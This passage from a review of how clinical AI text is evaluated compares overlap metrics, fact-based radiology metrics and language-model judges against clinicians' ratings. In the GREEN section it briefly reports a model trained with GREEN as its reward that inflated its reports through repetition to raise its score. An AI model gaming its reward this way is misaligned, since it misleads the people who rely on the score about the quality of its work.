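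Agreement is weaker for individual answers. In *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases*, the Spearman correlation with physicians' scores was 0.41 for BERTScore, 0.36 for BLEU and 0.33 for ROUGE-L. GPT-4 reached 0.76 when it graded the same answers and was given the references. *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach*, a pilot study, also found low correlations between metrics and experts, though BERTScore did better than the other metrics.

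Two imaging studies found moderate agreement. One, *PETAR* (Maqbool, Lee and colleagues, 2025), presents a system that describes single abnormalities on PET scans, which show activity in the body's tissues. Five nuclear medicine physicians rated its descriptions and the original physicians' descriptions in 116 pairs. The correlation with their ratings was 0.51 for BERTScore, 0.47 for ROUGE and 0.21 for BLEU. GREEN, which uses a language model to look for clinical errors, had the highest correlation at 0.59, but with so few pairs its lead over BERTScore could be due to chance.

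The physicians had instructions to ignore errors in measurements such as tumour size. The system sometimes invented measurements, but other software could supply the correct values. The correlations therefore don't show whether the metrics would detect a wrong tumour size, an error that could matter a great deal if a hospital used the text without correcting it.

Wu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Skill Gap in Clinical CBCT Interpretation with CBCTRepD*, compared dental CT reports written by novice, intermediate and senior radiologists, by an AI system, and by radiologists editing the system's drafts. BLEU and ROUGE-L scores correlated negatively with omissions (−0.45 to −0.48) and with incorrect statements (−0.32 to −0.36). The fact-based part of the 2023 study showed the same pattern more strongly.

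In the dental study, the AI system had a higher average ROUGE-L than the intermediate radiologists (0.47 to 0.41), but expert radiologists rated its reports less suitable for clinical use (an average of 2.91 to 2.42, where lower is better). The researchers suspect that the system's standard phrases raised its score without making its findings more accurate. When novices edited AI drafts, their reports' ROUGE-L rose by 29% and they left out fewer findings, but incorrect statements became more common in some dental specialties and less common in others.

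The most recent of these comparisons, *When Reasoning Hurts* (Faisal, 2026), had no clinician raters. It tested three models on 326 conversations, with their built-in reasoning on or off and with or without a similar example note. Faisal scored the notes with two language-model judges and with the average of seven metrics, including three forms of ROUGE and two of BERTScore. GPT-5.4 without reasoning ranked first by both methods. With reasoning on, its notes scored much lower by both methods, and its average metric score fell from 0.515 to 0.454 when it had no example note.

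This agreement is encouraging but doesn't show that clinicians would agree too. The judges saw the reference notes, so they may have rewarded similar wording, just as ROUGE does. The overall averages give equal weight to three datasets, though one contributed only ten test conversations.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies in the table measured agreement in different ways. A positive correlation means that higher metric scores went with better judgements, except for Van Veen and colleagues, who ignored the direction of the correlation.

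| Study | Texts | Level | Clinicians' judgement | BERTScore | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Veen and colleagues | Summaries by one model | Text | Size of preference | About 0.2 | About 0.2 |
| *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases* | Answers to patients | Text | Physicians' score | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Maqbool and colleagues | Single PET findings | Text | Physicians' ratings | 0.51 | 0.47 |
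| Wu, Niu and colleagues | Dental CT reports | Text | Clinicians' preference | Not reported | 0.53 to 0.56 |
| Soni and Demner-Fushman | Answers by 28 systems | System | Whether the answer addresses the question | 0.56 (tau) | 0.44 (tau) |

The dental figure covers both BLEU and ROUGE-L and was only 0.34 to 0.39 for radiologists' preferences. Kendall's tau also tends to be lower than a Spearman correlation for the same agreement. A tau of 0.56 corresponds to a Spearman of roughly 0.75, so the gap between the patient-question study and the others is larger than it appears.

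How well the metrics agree with clinicians depends partly on the task. There are few correct ways to describe a single PET finding, so a mismatch in wording often means that the system named the wrong organ or side. There are many good ways to answer a patient, so a difference in wording is weaker evidence of a poor answer.

Length also matters. A single wrong word affects the score of a one-sentence finding far more than that of a long note. But CONSULT-FACTS had the longest notes and the strongest correlations of the three fact-based datasets, so long texts don't always produce weak agreement. A mismatch in length or detail between output and reference may weaken agreement more than length itself. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, physicians' notes had a ROUGE-2 of 0.088, compared with 0.322 for a model's more detailed notes.

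References can also contain information that the system never received. Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026), in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, used a language model to split 200 physician-written discharge summaries into 33,522 facts and look for each one in earlier notes from the same hospital stay. The model found support for only 18.8% of the facts. The rest may include decisions made at discharge, such as medication changes and follow-up appointments. The test counted only full and direct support, so a looser standard would give a higher percentage.

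Llama 3.3 reproduced about 33% of the physicians' supported facts and 2% of their unsupported ones. ROUGE-L and BLEU tracked its overlap with the physicians more closely on unsupported facts than on supported ones. A higher ROUGE-L on such summaries may therefore reflect lucky guesses about the discharge plan more than faithful summarising. BERTScore showed the same tendency for Llama but no clear one for a medical model.

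The range of quality among the systems can have an even larger effect on the correlation. Across the 12 combinations of model and settings in Faisal's published averages, the seven-metric score has a correlation of 0.90 with the GPT-5.4 mini judge. Without the two combinations in which GPT-5.4 used reasoning, which were by far the worst according to this judge, the correlation is only 0.50. The metrics identified the two bad configurations well but were much less reliable at ranking the ten similar ones. A study that includes novices' reports or very weak models will likewise tend to find higher correlations than one that compares only good systems, as a hospital usually has to do.

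### How well clinicians agree with one another

A metric can't agree closely with clinicians' ratings if the clinicians disagree among themselves. Many studies rate notes with the nine-item Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9). According to *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, a rater scores a note from 1 to 5 on each item: up to date, accurate, thorough, useful, organised, comprehensible, succinct, synthesised and consistent. The total ranges from 9 to 45.

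A dangerous note can still get a high total score. A note with the lowest mark for accuracy and full marks on the other eight items scores 41 out of 45. The definitions also leave much to the rater's judgment. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* defines a thorough note as one that documents all the issues important to the patient. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* points out that the instrument relies on subjective ratings and does not check for particular components, so it has no separate item for a missing allergy.

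The PDQI-9 was designed for notes written by clinicians. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) adapted it into the PDSQI-9, for summaries written by language models. The new version drops the items on being up to date and consistent, whose content other items now cover, and adds items on citations and stigmatising language. It also redefines the remaining items to account for hallucinations and omissions. Seven physicians used it to make 779 evaluations of summaries for 200 patients, and the junior physicians typically took about 11 minutes per evaluation.

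Two measures of agreement gave very different impressions. The intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.867, which sounds excellent, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.575. For the item on accuracy the figures were 0.791 and 0.394. On both measures, 1 is perfect agreement. The ICC here describes how reliable the average of several raters is, while alpha describes agreement between individuals. With k raters, a standard formula converts one into the other approximately:

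Reliability of one rater = ICC / (k − (k − 1) × ICC)

An ICC of 0.867 for five raters implies a reliability of 0.57 for a single rater, almost the same as alpha. The PDSQI-9 is therefore reliable when a hospital averages several physicians' ratings, but much less so when one physician rates each summary.

This limits how much agreement a study can find. If raters' errors are random, the highest correlation a perfect metric could reach is the square root of the ratings' reliability. For accuracy ratings, that is about 0.63 against one rater and 0.89 against the average of five. A metric with a correlation of 0.5 with a single rater may therefore be better than it looks. Croxford and colleagues told the models to put errors into some of the summaries so that quality would vary. Agreement could well be lower on ordinary summaries, most of which are fairly good.

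*A Bilingual Arabic-English Ambient AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation* compared two groups of evaluators who scored 55 notes with a modified PDQI-9. Their scores for freedom from hallucination matched 74.5% of the time and never differed by more than one point, but kappa was 0, meaning they agreed no more often than expected by chance. This can happen when nearly every note gets a high score, because the groups will then agree on most notes even if they disagree about which few are flawed. Such ratings are almost useless for testing a metric because they barely vary, and the variation is mostly noise.

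In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, pairs of junior doctors rated summaries of 31 calls about patients with heart attacks. Their scores matched 62% of the time, with an average weighted kappa of 0.19.

Counting specific errors may be more reliable than rating overall quality. Annotators' error counts in the 2023 note study had an average correlation of 0.67 with one another, although that study used different texts. Researchers can also use error counts to test a metric separately on omissions and hallucinations, which they can't do with a single quality rating.

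### What the scores are still useful for

Researchers still use these metrics to rank systems. *Overview of BioASQ 2026* (2026), for example, lists the top two teams in each language of a clinical summarisation contest by BERTScore, alongside ROUGE scores and ratings from a language-model judge. Ranking by these metrics is defensible for shortlisting from a large field, but small gaps between the leading teams mean little.

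The scores are most useful for catching regressions, where a new version of a system is worse than the old one. A developer can run both versions on the same few hundred conversations and compare the scores note by note. Because the references stay the same, many of their faults affect both versions equally. A large drop can be a sign of a missing section, a truncated note or a faulty instruction. In Faisal's study, turning on reasoning lowered GPT-5.4's ROUGE-1 from 0.523 to 0.422, a drop large enough to investigate. BERTScore fell only from 0.872 to 0.860, so the threshold for concern has to reflect each metric's normal range. Running the old version twice gives an idea of how much the scores vary when nothing has changed.

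Precision and recall are more informative here than F1 alone. A fall in recall suggests the new version leaves more out, and a fall in precision suggests it adds material or has become wordier. Reading the notes with the largest falls usually shows which. A stable score is much weaker evidence that nothing has gone wrong, because a serious fabrication may barely lower it.

ROUGE can also measure how much clinicians change a draft before they sign it, as in the emergency discharge study. For this purpose, the evaluator wants to measure similarity of wording itself and needs no separate reference. But a high score can mean either that the draft was good or that the doctor didn't read it carefully.

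## Metrics that compare clinical facts

Doctors care whether a text has the facts right, so a better metric would compare the facts in an output with those in the reference. Fact-based metrics do this by using software to turn each text into a set of facts, such as labels, linked terms or short claims, and then comparing the two sets. Researchers developed most of these metrics for radiology, where a report is largely a series of short findings and many systems now draft reports directly from images.

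### Comparing labels with CheXbert

CheXbert is a language model that reads a chest X-ray report and fills in a checklist of 14 categories, including pneumonia, an enlarged heart and pleural effusion (fluid around a lung). To compute CheXbert F1, an evaluator runs the model on the generated report and the reference report, and treats the reference's labels as the correct answers. If the reference mentions an effusion and pneumonia and the generated report mentions only the effusion, precision is 100%, recall is 50% and F1 is 0.67. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* (Tran, Pal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of report-writing systems, more than half of which used CheXbert.

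A checklist doesn't record wording, so a correct paraphrase doesn't lower the score. But it also doesn't record the side, size or severity of a finding. A breathing tube that sits too deep and one in the right place both count as "support devices", and a finding with no category cannot affect the score. A newer labeller, SRR-BERT, has 55 labels, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

### Comparing graphs with RadGraph F1

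RadGraph F1 keeps more detail. A trained model labels the anatomical terms and observations in each report as entities and links related ones to form a graph. The metric then measures how much the two graphs overlap.

Suppose the reference says "Small left pleural effusion" and the output says "Small right pleural effusion". In simplified form, the reference graph has four entities ("small", "left", "pleural" and "effusion") and three relations: "small" describes "effusion", "left" describes "pleural", and "pleural" gives the location of "effusion". The output's graph is the same size and shares three entities and two relations with it:

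- Entity F1 = 3/4 = 0.75
- Relation F1 = 2/3 = 0.67
- RadGraph F1 = the average of the two = 0.71

The output puts the fluid on the wrong side of the chest but still gets 0.71.

This is the original version of the metric. Later versions differ in how much of an entity and its relations must match. *RadEval* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a free software package that computes many radiology metrics, gives three versions of the score for the same system's reports: 27.4, 24.8 and 17.6 out of 100. A RadGraph F1 score is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper names the version.

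### Counting errors with GREEN and RadCliQ

GREEN uses a language model with 7 billion parameters to list an output's errors. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) reprints the instructions. The model must look for false findings, missing findings, wrong locations, wrong severities, comparisons with earlier scans that the reference does not make, and missing comparisons. It also sorts the errors into clinically significant and insignificant ones. The score leaves out the insignificant errors:

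GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors)

A report with six matched findings and two significant errors scores 0.75. The score is the same whether the model missed two life-threatening findings or misjudged the severity of two moderate ones.

The GREEN score depends on the model's judgement of what matches and what is significant. The instructions also tell the model to evaluate only findings that appear in both reports, which is unhelpful because a false or missing finding appears in only one. The score can also reward padding. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that used GREEN as the reward for training a report-writing model. The reports became up to 2.5 times as long, mostly through repetition, perhaps because a repeated correct finding can count as another match.

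RadCliQ predicts the number of errors in a report by combining BLEU, BERTScore, RadGraph F1 and a similarity score based on CheXbert in a linear formula, with weights fitted to radiologists' error counts. Its output is harder to interpret than GREEN's because it doesn't identify the errors. An error that none of the four scores picks up will barely change the RadCliQ score.

### Checking claims with DocLens

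*DOCLENS* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a more flexible unit, the claim, a short sentence that states one fact. GPT-4 splits each text into claims. A checker then tests whether the other text entails each claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the text is.

- Claim recall = reference claims that the output entails / all reference claims
- Claim precision = output claims that the reference entails / all output claims

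"Small left pleural effusion" contains three claims: there is a pleural effusion, it is on the left, and it is small. The table shows how four outputs score against this phrase. A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung.

| Output | Correct? | CheXbert F1 | RadGraph F1 | Claim recall | Claim precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left pleural fluid, small | Yes | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Left pleural effusion | Leaves out the size | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
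| Small right pleural effusion | Wrong side | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Small left pleural effusion and pneumothorax | Invents a collapsed lung | 0.67 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

RadGraph F1 scores the version with the invented pneumothorax highest and the correct rewording lowest. CheXbert F1 detects the invented pneumothorax but not the wrong-side error. Only the claim scores rank the correct rewording highest, assuming the checker makes no mistakes.

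Claim scores depend on how finely the software splits the text. If it keeps "small left pleural effusion" as a single claim, the wrong-side output has a recall and precision of 0 instead of 0.67. Claim scores from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same splitting method.

The scores also depend on which model checks the claims. On MedNLI, a test of entailment between clinical sentences, GPT-4 was correct about 92% of the time, and TRUE, a smaller model trained specifically to judge entailment, was correct 82% of the time. At those rates, a note with 50 claims would have about four wrong verdicts from GPT-4 and nine from TRUE. Mistral, a small open model, did not count "clear bilaterally" as support for a claim that the lungs had no wheezes or rales, although a doctor would. It also marked as supported a claim that a heart murmur was unchanged, when the note mentioned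 only the murmur. All three models are old, and current ones probably make fewer such errors.

Xie and colleagues had medical experts judge the completeness of paired generated notes. For the assessment and plan section, the experts' judgements had a Spearman correlation of 0.73 with claim recall and −0.39 with ROUGE-L recall. For the examination section, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.33. The gap between the metrics would be smaller on ordinary notes, because the study used only pairs that the two metrics ranked in opposite orders. The experts also judged completeness by estimating what share of the reference claims each note supported, which is very close to the definition of claim recall.

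Claim precision counts a true statement as an error if the reference note omits it. DocLens therefore also checks sentences against the source conversation when a system cites the parts that support them. This check measures citation recall, the share of sentences fully supported by their cited passages. It can expose a hallucination without a reference note, but it also penalizes a true sentence with the wrong citation and, like VeriFact, cannot detect omissions.

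Finding omissions without a reference summary requires a list of the facts in the source and some way to decide which ones belong in the summary. MED-OMIT, which Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses language models to list the facts in a doctor–patient conversation and find those missing from the summary. It weights each fact by its effect on the list of possible diagnoses. This is better than treating every remark as essential, but it probably undervalues facts that matter more for treatment than for diagnosis, such as a penicillin allergy.

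### Entailment and copied text in hospital summaries

*A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization* (Adams, Zucker and Elhadad, 2023) is an early test of metrics that check a summary against its source. A model that predates the current generation summarised the hospital stays of 29 patients with HIV. Six clinicians compared each condition, drug and action in the summaries with the patient's notes. They found errors in 18% of these items: 11% had incorrect details, 4% were not in the notes, and 3% lacked a detail needed to avoid a misleading impression. They judged 57% of the incorrect details critical.

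Adams and colleagues correlated each metric with the share of faulty items in each of the 245 sentences. The correlation was 0.54 for BARTScore, which, like MedBARTScore, uses a language model's probabilities, and 0.45 for an entailment model. Measuring the share of a sentence's words that came from the notes gave 0.46. The summaries copied heavily, and copied text was usually right, so a metric could do fairly well without recognising errors.

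Copied text can still be dangerous. One summary repeated the phrase "Rest - as per assessment" from an earlier note, although by then the patient was gravely ill. Copying also explains why training the metrics on clinical text slightly lowered their correlations. But on the quarter of sentences with the least copying, the clinically trained versions of BARTScore had correlations of 0.42 and 0.43, compared with 0.30 for the general version. Current language models tend to rephrase more, so the results on these sentences are probably the better guide to how the metrics would perform today.

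Metrics agreed best with the clinicians when given only a few relevant sentences from the notes. When given as much of the record as they could process, agreement varied widely, and one metric had a correlation of −0.17. Missing details were the hardest errors to detect because recognising them requires understanding the patient's whole history.

### Agreement with radiologists

Xu and colleagues tested radiology metrics on 624 generated reports, three for each of 208 imaging studies. Radiologists marked the errors in each report and decided which were clinically significant. The table gives Kendall's tau between each metric and the number of significant errors, so negative values mean agreement with the radiologists.

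| Metric | Tau, all reports together | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GREEN | −0.18 | −0.25 to −0.12 |
| SRR-BERT | −0.13 | −0.19 to −0.07 |
| RadCliQ | −0.11 | −0.16 to −0.05 |
| ROUGE | −0.04 | −0.09 to 0.02 |
| BERTScore | −0.03 | −0.09 to 0.03 |
| RadGraph F1 | −0.01 | −0.07 to 0.05 |
| CheXbert | 0.07 | 0.01 to 0.14 |

Even GREEN's agreement is weak. Ignoring ties, it puts only about 59% of pairs of reports in the right order. Reports with higher CheXbert scores tended to have a slightly higher number of significant errors, although a higher score is supposed to indicate a better report. One possible reason is that patients with many abnormalities give a system more labels to match and more chances to make a mistake.

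Comparing only reports on the same images removes such differences between patients, and doing so changed the ranking. GREEN still came first (−0.20), but BERTScore (−0.16) and BLEU (−0.15) came next. For missed findings alone, CheXbert had a tau of −0.50, compared with −0.25 for GREEN. This makes sense because leaving out a finding usually removes a label. No metric showed a statistically significant relationship with false findings, wrong locations or wrong severities.

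The ranking within studies is uncertain. The method drops studies in which a metric gives tied scores, so BLEU's figure covers only 89 of the 208 studies and BERTScore's 188. When Corbière and colleagues reran the metrics on the same reports, GREEN's agreement was about the same (0.21, with the sign reversed so that higher is better), but BERTScore's fell from 0.16 to 0.06.

Pooling reports from different patients also made metrics look better than they were on ReXVal, the benchmark researchers most often use to test them. ReXVal has 50 chest X-rays with four candidate reports each, and six radiologists counted the errors. Across all 200 reports, ROUGE-L agrees with their counts at a respectable tau of 0.56. But Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026) found in *RadRef* that report length alone has a tau of 0.55 with the number of errors. When they compared reports on the same X-ray, ROUGE-L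 picked the better one 50% of the time, no better than chance. The fact-based metrics did better, with RadGraph F1 right 65% of the time and GREEN 74%.

### ReEvalMed's criticism of how researchers test metrics

Li, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *ReEvalMed* that a high correlation with ReXVal's error counts does not by itself show that a metric is clinically reliable. ReXVal's radiologists often disagreed about the errors. For clinically significant errors of a given type, the average correlation between two radiologists ranged from 0.12 to 0.55, and for insignificant errors it was sometimes slightly negative. The radiologists also did not record why they considered an error significant, so nobody can check whether a metric's scores reflect the same reasons.

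The criticism is strongest for individual types of error. Most tests use the average of all six radiologists, which has a reliability of about 0.8 if two radiologists correlate at 0.4. Experts also agreed well on the total number of errors, with a published tau of 0.81.

Li and colleagues built a more direct test from 400 pairs of reports. In half, a language model introduced a clinically significant error, such as changing a 3 cm mass to 8 cm. In the other half, it made a harmless change, such as replacing "left retrocardiac" with "behind the heart on the left". Clinicians checked all the pairs. A good metric should score the harmful changes low and the harmless ones high.

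| Metric | Average score, harmful changes | Average score, harmless changes |
|---|---|---|
| GREEN | 74.3 | 74.8 |
| CheXbert F1 | 87.7 | 90.4 |
| RadGraph F1 | 81.4 | 58.6 |
| ROUGE-L | 87.9 | 66.0 |
| BERTScore | 97.3 | 93.0 |

None of these metrics separates the two groups well. CheXbert F1 averaged 99.9 on reports that put a finding in the wrong place, as expected from its checklist.

The design exaggerates the problem for some metrics. The harmful pairs kept most of the surrounding text, while many of the harmless pairs contained only the changed passage. This shared text alone would raise the harmful pairs' scores on overlap-based metrics, which probably explains much of the gap for ROUGE-L and RadGraph F1. The difference in surrounding text also affects GREEN. A text with nine matched findings and one significant error scores 0.90, but a text with only one finding scores 0 if GREEN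 counts a harmless change as an error. A fairer test would use the same amount of surrounding text in both groups.

*Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026), which uses the same test, argues that a single score cannot distinguish significant errors from harmless ones because both may lower it by the same amount. Counting the two kinds of error separately and reporting both counts would avoid this, and GREEN's model already produces both.

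### Giving urgent findings more weight

CRIMSON, a metric for chest X-ray reports, is designed to penalize serious errors more heavily (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.2 extracts the abnormal findings from the two reports being compared and gives each finding a weight of 1 if it is urgent, 0.5 if it would change the patient's care but is not urgent, 0.25 if it needs no action but is worth recording, and 0 if it is benign or expected. The model also receives the patient's age and the reason for the scan. For example, calcium in the aorta counts as expected at age 75 but may need follow-up at age 25.

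Suppose the reference reports a tension pneumothorax, which can kill within minutes, and a lung nodule that needs follow-up. The pneumothorax has a weight of 1 and the nodule 0.5, for a total of 1.5. An output that mentions only the pneumothorax scores 1/1.5, or 0.67, while one that mentions only the nodule scores 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. Claim recall would be 0.5 for both outputs if each finding were one claim. False findings lower the weighted score according to their weights and can make it negative.

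CRIMSON ranked the reports as radiologists did in all 30 cases of a test its developers designed, while GREEN did so in 10 and RadGraph F1 in 5. That test favours CRIMSON because some of the cases depend on the patient's age or the reason for the scan, which the other metrics don't take as input. The difference between CRIMSON and GREEN was much smaller on ReXVal, where tau with the number of significant errors was 0.61 to 0.71 for CRIMSON and 0.62 to 0.70 for GREEN across the four sets of reports. Agreement with a count of significant errors may not be the best test of a metric that weights them, but the result is still only weak evidence that weighting improves on GREEN.

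CRIMSON also ignores normal findings, to avoid penalising differences in style between radiologists. Corbière and colleagues object that a normal finding can be the most important one in the report. If a doctor orders a scan to look for a lung clot, "no pulmonary embolism" is the answer to the question, and CRIMSON would not penalise a system for leaving it out. Their own metric, RadMatch, extracts both normal and abnormal findings from the generated and reference reports, matches them, and grades each difference by its urgency.

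Three radiologists reviewed RadMatch's decisions on 60 pairs of reports. They confirmed 98.5% of the matches and 93.6% of the errors, but agreed with the rating for only 75 of the 100 errors RadMatch called significant. They could see its decisions as they worked, which may have made them more likely to agree. Even so, the results suggest that RadMatch is better at finding errors than at judging how much they matter.

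Metrics that rely on a reference cannot detect a finding that both the reference and the output leave out. RadRef avoids this by comparing the report with the X-ray itself, so it can also check a draft before any radiologist has written a report. A vision-language model (one that reads images as well as text) estimates the probability of each of 69 possible findings, and the report gains or loses credit depending on whether it agrees with those estimates. On ReXVal, RadRef picked the better report 73% of the time, close to GREEN's 74%, but RadRef's figure covers only the 62% of pairs to which it gave different scores. However, RadRef may miss the same findings as the drafting system, since both use AI models to read the same image.

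### Extraction errors and unfamiliar reports

A fact-based metric can lower a correct report's score because its software misread the text. This is more likely when the reports differ from those the metric was designed for. Corbière and colleagues compared metrics on three sets of chest X-ray reports and a new set of chest and abdominal CT reports, which are longer than the X-ray reports and contain more measurements. The table gives each metric's tau with the radiologists' error counts, and this time higher values mean better agreement. The ReXVal column uses all errors, while the others use only significant ones.

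| Metric | ReXVal | RadEval's reports | RadPref | Body CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadMatch | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| CRIMSON | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| GREEN | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| RadCliQ | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.06 |

GREEN and RadCliQ do well on ReXVal but poorly on body CT. GREEN's design drew on ReXVal's error categories, and the team that created ReXVal also created RadCliQ, so both metrics may suit that benchmark better than others. The CT set is also hard for people, as two radiologists counted the significant errors in the same CT reports and their counts had a tau of only 0.40. Others need to confirm RadMatch's lead on CT, because its developers, at the company Raidium, also built the CT test.

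Outside radiology, fact-based metrics have to handle a wider range of vocabulary. *PsychBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used an F1 for matching psychiatric terms, such as symptoms and the course of an illness. GPT-4 scored the lowest of 16 models, 11.7 out of 100, when it explained how it had distinguished between possible diagnoses, but in a separate task it was the most accurate at naming the main diagnosis. Its explanations may have been poor, since the tasks differ, or it may have described the right symptoms in terms that the reference didn't use.

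The choice of extraction model also matters. RadMatch gave similar results with seven language models, but its tau on body CT fell to 0.17 with MedGemma 1.5 4B, a small medical model that often failed to produce a valid list of matches.

Separating extraction from comparison did not clearly make RadMatch more accurate. When its developers gave the same language model both reports and asked only for the number of significant errors, tau was 0.81 on ReXVal and 0.42 on body CT, compared with 0.79 and 0.45 for the full procedure. The main benefit of the full procedure is that a radiologist can trace each counted error to a particular finding and overrule it.

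## Language models as judges of clinical text

A language-model judge is a language model instructed to grade another system's output. Evaluators usually give it the source (such as a consultation transcript), the output (such as a note based on that transcript) and a rubric of criteria and marks. Some add a reference answer. The judge returns a grade, a list of errors or both, often with a short explanation. Because it has the source, it can in principle catch a false statement that ROUGE would score highly, and accept a true one that the reference leaves out.

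Suppose a patient mentions a three-day cough and a penicillin allergy, and the system's note records only the cough. Evaluators could set up a judge in several ways:

- Single score: the judge reads the transcript and the note and gives a mark, such as 4 out of 5 for thoroughness. The mark doesn't show what is missing.
- Pairwise choice: the judge reads two notes on the same consultation and picks the better one. This can rank systems, but the winning note may also lack the allergy.
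- Jury: several models, or several runs of one model, grade the note, and software averages their marks or takes a majority vote. In some versions the models discuss the note first.
- Per-fact check: a model lists the facts in the transcript and then looks for each one in the note. The result can name the missing allergy. DocLens does something similar with the claims in a reference note.

In *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found that 42 of 49 studies used single scores, seven used pairwise choices and six used multi-step designs with several agents.

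### Agreement beyond chance

The usual way to test a judge is to compare its grades with clinicians' grades of the same texts. The share of matching grades can mislead if most texts get the same grade. Suppose a clinician and a judge each pass 90 of 100 notes and fail ten, but only two of the failed notes are the same. They agree on 84 notes, which sounds good. Two graders who each failed ten notes at random would agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

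Kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Here kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or only 0.11. The judge passed eight of the ten notes that the clinician failed. For marks on a scale, weighted kappa gives partial credit when the two marks are close. With quadratic weights, a disagreement of two points counts four times as much as a disagreement of one.

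The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits numerical ratings. In its simplest form it is:

ICC = variance between texts / (variance between texts + variance from raters and chance)

If raters agree closely, nearly all the variation comes from real differences between the texts, and the ICC is close to 1.

Kappa and the ICC both tend to fall when the texts are all of similar quality, so a judge's agreement with clinicians means little without the clinicians' agreement with one another on the same texts. In MedHELM, a set of medical benchmarks that Li, Akhtar and colleagues discuss, a jury of models had an ICC of 0.47 with clinicians, while the clinicians had an ICC of 0.43 with one another. The jury agreed with clinicians about as well as they agreed with one another, but this doesn't prove that its grades were right, since clinicians who disagree this much can't all be right.

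### Judges that come close to clinicians

The best-known favourable result concerns summaries of patients' records. Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, gave several models the same notes, summaries and PDSQI-9 rubric that seven physicians had used. On 40 test summaries, OpenAI's o3-mini with five worked examples reached an ICC of 0.818 with the physicians. Each evaluation took o3-mini 22 seconds and cost about five cents, while a physician needed about ten minutes. Replacing one of the physicians with o3-mini did not significantly change the panel's reliability.

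The ICC compares the median of seven physicians' scores with the median of seven runs of the judge, so it doesn't measure how well a single run agrees with a single physician. The typical difference between the medians was zero, but at least a quarter of the scores differed by a point or more in the same direction, and a statistical test confirmed that the judge and the physicians differed systematically. Some of the team work for Epic Systems, which sells health record software and would benefit from a cheap way to check its summaries.

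Discussion between judges didn't help. The best group of agents had an ICC of 0.768. In one case, o3-mini on its own gave a summary 3 out of 5 for organisation because one event was out of place, which matched the physicians' score. When two o3-mini agents discussed the summary, both praised its chronological order and they settled on 5.

Agreement can be higher still on a narrow task with explicit categories. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (2026) tested a judge on an AI system's answers to patients' questions about surgery. The judge and the physicians sorted the answers into four categories and agreed on 93.1% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.852.

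Results are less consistent when one judge handles several tasks. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, collected physicians' scores from seven studies of clinical reasoning and compared them with scores given by eight models. For the three proprietary models, the table shows the share of scores close to the physicians' (within one point on a five-point scale, or within 10% of the maximum on other scales), with weighted kappa in brackets.

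| What the judge graded | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Physicians with one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses in published puzzle cases | 87% (0.65) | 74% (0.56) | 83% (0.62) | 92% (0.68) |
| Diagnostic reasoning, 19-point rubric | 30% (0.54) | 28% (0.48) | 68% (0.80) | 67% (0.92) |
| Management decisions | 71% (0.86) | 84% (0.88) | 80% (0.88) | 95% (0.90) |
| Consultation notes | 75% (0.58) | 82% (0.81) | 78% (0.71) | 77% (0.83) |
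| Emergency department diagnoses | 87% (0.72) | 91% (0.77) | 86% (0.73) | 88% (0.66) |

By the percentages, at least one judge matched the physicians on three of the five tasks, but no judge did so on all of them. By kappa, the judges matched the physicians only on the emergency cases, though Claude came very close on the consultation notes. The physicians' figures cover only answers that at least two physicians scored, so small gaps are not meaningful.

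No judge was consistently strict or lenient. Claude gave the lowest average score of the three judges on the puzzle cases, 71% of the maximum compared with the physicians' 88%, but the highest on the emergency cases, 82% compared with the physicians' 78%. A hospital that measured Claude's strictness on one task and corrected for it on the other would move Claude's scores further from the physicians'.

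Buckley and colleagues also trained a smaller open model, Qwen3-32B, on physicians' scores for 2 to 46 cases per task. Its percentage agreement with physicians rose by 4 to 15 points on all five tasks and reached the physicians' level on three. Better instructions and worked examples did not help consistently. On the emergency cases, kappa fell from 0.68 to 0.60 although percentage agreement rose, which is a good reason to report both measures.

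A trained judge also picks up leniency from the grades it is trained on. In one puzzle case, the patient's racing heart came from a fistula, an abnormal passage between the esophagus and the sac around the heart, that formed after a heart procedure. GPT-5 suggested an overactive thyroid and two rhythm disorders, and the trained judge gave the list full marks. Buckley and colleagues call this score borderline, but none of the three diagnoses is the fistula.

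### Judges and missing facts

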